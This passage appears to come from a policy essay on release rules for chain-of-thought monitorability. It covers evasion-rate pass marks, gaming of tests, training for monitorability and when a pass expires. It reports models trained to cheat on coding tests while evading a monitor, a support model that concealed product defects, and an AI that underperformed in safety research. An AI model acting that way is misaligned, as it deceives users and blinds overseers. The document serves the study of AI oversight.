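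But small increases in the evasion rate can add up quickly. Suppose the rule tolerates a 25% relative increase with each release. A developer that starts at 1% and uses the full allowance each time would pass every comparison and reach 9.3% after ten releases. If releases came 75 days apart, as OpenAI's two Astra system cards did, that would take about two years.

Small tests make this worse. If the old model evaded the monitor in 3 of 300 runs and the new one in 6 of 300, the difference could easily be chance. A rule that blocks a release only when there is a statistically clear increase in evasion would often pass a model that evades the monitor twice as often as the old one.

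A strict rule against any decline has the opposite problem. If more capable models tend to be harder to monitor, as OpenAI expects, the rule could block nearly every improved model, including one with an evasion rate far below any sensible absolute limit. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a September blog post, argues that chain-of-thought monitoring will probably never again be as easy as it is now. If so, a developer would soon have to abandon the rule or stop releasing better models.

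The absolute mark should therefore decide the release, since it is tied to the harm the developer is trying to limit. The comparison with the last model is more useful as a warning. A rise from 0.01% to 0.1% in tier 2 leaves the model below the mark, but the developer should find out what caused the increase before training the next model.

### Does a number invite gaming?

A published pass mark gives a developer a reason to improve the measured rate by any available means, such as choosing side tasks that are easy to spot, training on the test or trying several versions until one passes. Public test sets make this easier. Guan and colleagues released most of OpenAI's monitorability datasets in April 2026, which lets outsiders check the methods but also means later models could train on the tasks.

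Gaming can happen without any intent to cheat. Schulz points out that when developers use a monitor to find and fix alignment problems, the problems that remain are the ones the monitor misses. The model may then do well with that monitor because the developer has removed everything the monitor can detect.

These are good reasons to protect the test, but they don't justify having no number. An outside team can write side tasks that the developer doesn't see until the release test, and add a monitor that nobody used during development. The developer can register each test before running it and report every attempt, including those on versions it abandoned. Without a pass mark, a developer can choose favorable evidence at least as easily, and outsiders are less likely to notice.

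#### Training a model to be easier to monitor

Not every attempt to improve the number is gaming. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained models to write more informative chains of thought without using a monitor's verdicts. For each prompt, the model produces several chains of thought, each followed by an answer. The method then rewards a chain of thought for making its own answer more likely than the group's chains of thought do on average:

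reward = ln(P(answer given its own chain of thought) ÷ average P(answer given each chain of thought)) ÷ answer length

The training focuses on the least informative chains of thought. It also penalizes the model if the same text starts leading to different answers, so that the model can't easily give ordinary words a private meaning.

In one experiment, the researchers started with a small coding model that they had trained to cheat on tests while evading a monitor.

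| Version | Answers that cheated | Recall on cheating | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After, reward alone | 10.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| After, reward and penalty | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The full method helped substantially, but the evasion rate was still about 63%, far above the 20% mark for tier 1. The version trained with the reward alone had higher recall but also about five times as many false alarms. A rule based only on evasion would have favored that version, which is another reason to fix the false-positive rate first.

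Results were better for a customer-support model that had learned to conceal product defects. Recall rose from 39.5% to 93.1%, and the share of relevant answers that explicitly denied a defect fell from 55.6% to 24.5%. The resulting evasion rate of about 7% might pass tier 1, but it would be about 35 times the tier 2 threshold.

The method could also help keep models monitorable without making their reasoning much longer. After training had shortened a larger model's reasoning, the researchers recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on science questions and kept 80% of the reduction in length. But their monitorability score came from another model's ratings of the reasoning, not from an evasion test.

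Anwar and colleagues used models with deliberately induced problems, and did not test whether the gains survive further training or new pressure to evade monitors. A developer could reasonably use such training to reach a pass mark, as long as it then repeats the test with side tasks the model has not seen. The improvement would count only if it also appeared when testers told the model to hide what it was doing.

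#### Judgment without a number

The opposite objection is that a developer with no number can always find a reason to accept a little more evasion. Because OpenAI gave no number for the limit it promised after Astra, nobody outside the company can tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra came close to the limit, crossed it or led OpenAI to change it. thezvi says it was expected that the newer model would be better at evading monitors, and sees no sign that OpenAI has a plan to fix this.

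People who favor judgment over a fixed threshold can reply that a single number would miss important evidence. For example, GPT-6.1 Astra's underperformance in safety research might not have affected a standard evasion rate. OpenAI's decision to hold the model back also shows that a company can delay a release without a public pass mark.

Both points support using judgment in addition to a number. A developer should be free to hold back a model that passes, but not to release one that fails. It can correct a badly chosen mark if it publishes the change and its reasons, and applies the new mark only to models it has not yet tested. These restrictions reduce flexibility and will occasionally delay a safe model. That may not be justified for tier 1, where the losses are limited and a developer can recover from them. The delay is easier to justify for tier 2 and above.

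### When a pass should expire

Not every change that makes a pass lapse requires repeating the whole test.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New base model or architecture | All tests |
| Further training | Evasion tests in every tier and condition |
| New monitor or monitor instructions | Alarm level, then rescore the stored runs |
| False-alarm rate off target in real use | Alarm level, then rescore the stored runs |
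| New tools or reasoning settings | Tests in the affected tiers and conditions |
| More use than planned | Recalculate the pass marks |

Further training can affect monitorability even if it has nothing to do with concealment. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that flawed rewards can make a model's reasoning less monitorable. It also lists other possible causes, including accidental use of the chain of thought in grading. OpenAI discovered that it had made this mistake with several released models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. A developer that discovers such a mistake after a release test should check whether the affected training came after the tested version, and retest if it did.

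Even for an unchanged model, rising use and better concealment methods eventually make a pass out of date. How long it can last depends on how far the upper bound was below the mark:

time until expiry = doubling time × log₂(pass mark ÷ upper bound)

The next table applies this to tier 2. One column assumes that use doubles every six months. The other assumes that the evasion rate also doubles every three months because of better concealment, so the expected loss doubles every two months.

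| Clean runs | Upper bound | Expiry if only use grows | Expiry if evasion also rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,497 | 0.2% | Immediately | Immediately |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 6 months | 2 months |
| 5,990 | 0.05% | 12 months | 4 months |

A pass on the minimum test therefore doesn't cover any increase in the number of runs. A developer that plans to use the result for several months has to run a larger test or cap that number.

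The growth rates are invented, and published data are too sparse to provide reliable ones. But the assumptions behind a test can become outdated within months. In March 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor, and by September it was reporting a substantial decline in monitorability with Astra. Because this comparison is between different models, it doesn't show how quickly an unchanged model's evasion rate rises.

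For the invented model, a sensible rule is that each pass expires on the calculated date or at the three-month limit suggested earlier, whichever comes first. When a pass expires, the model loses permission for that tier until it passes again. It can keep working in any other tier where its pass is still valid.
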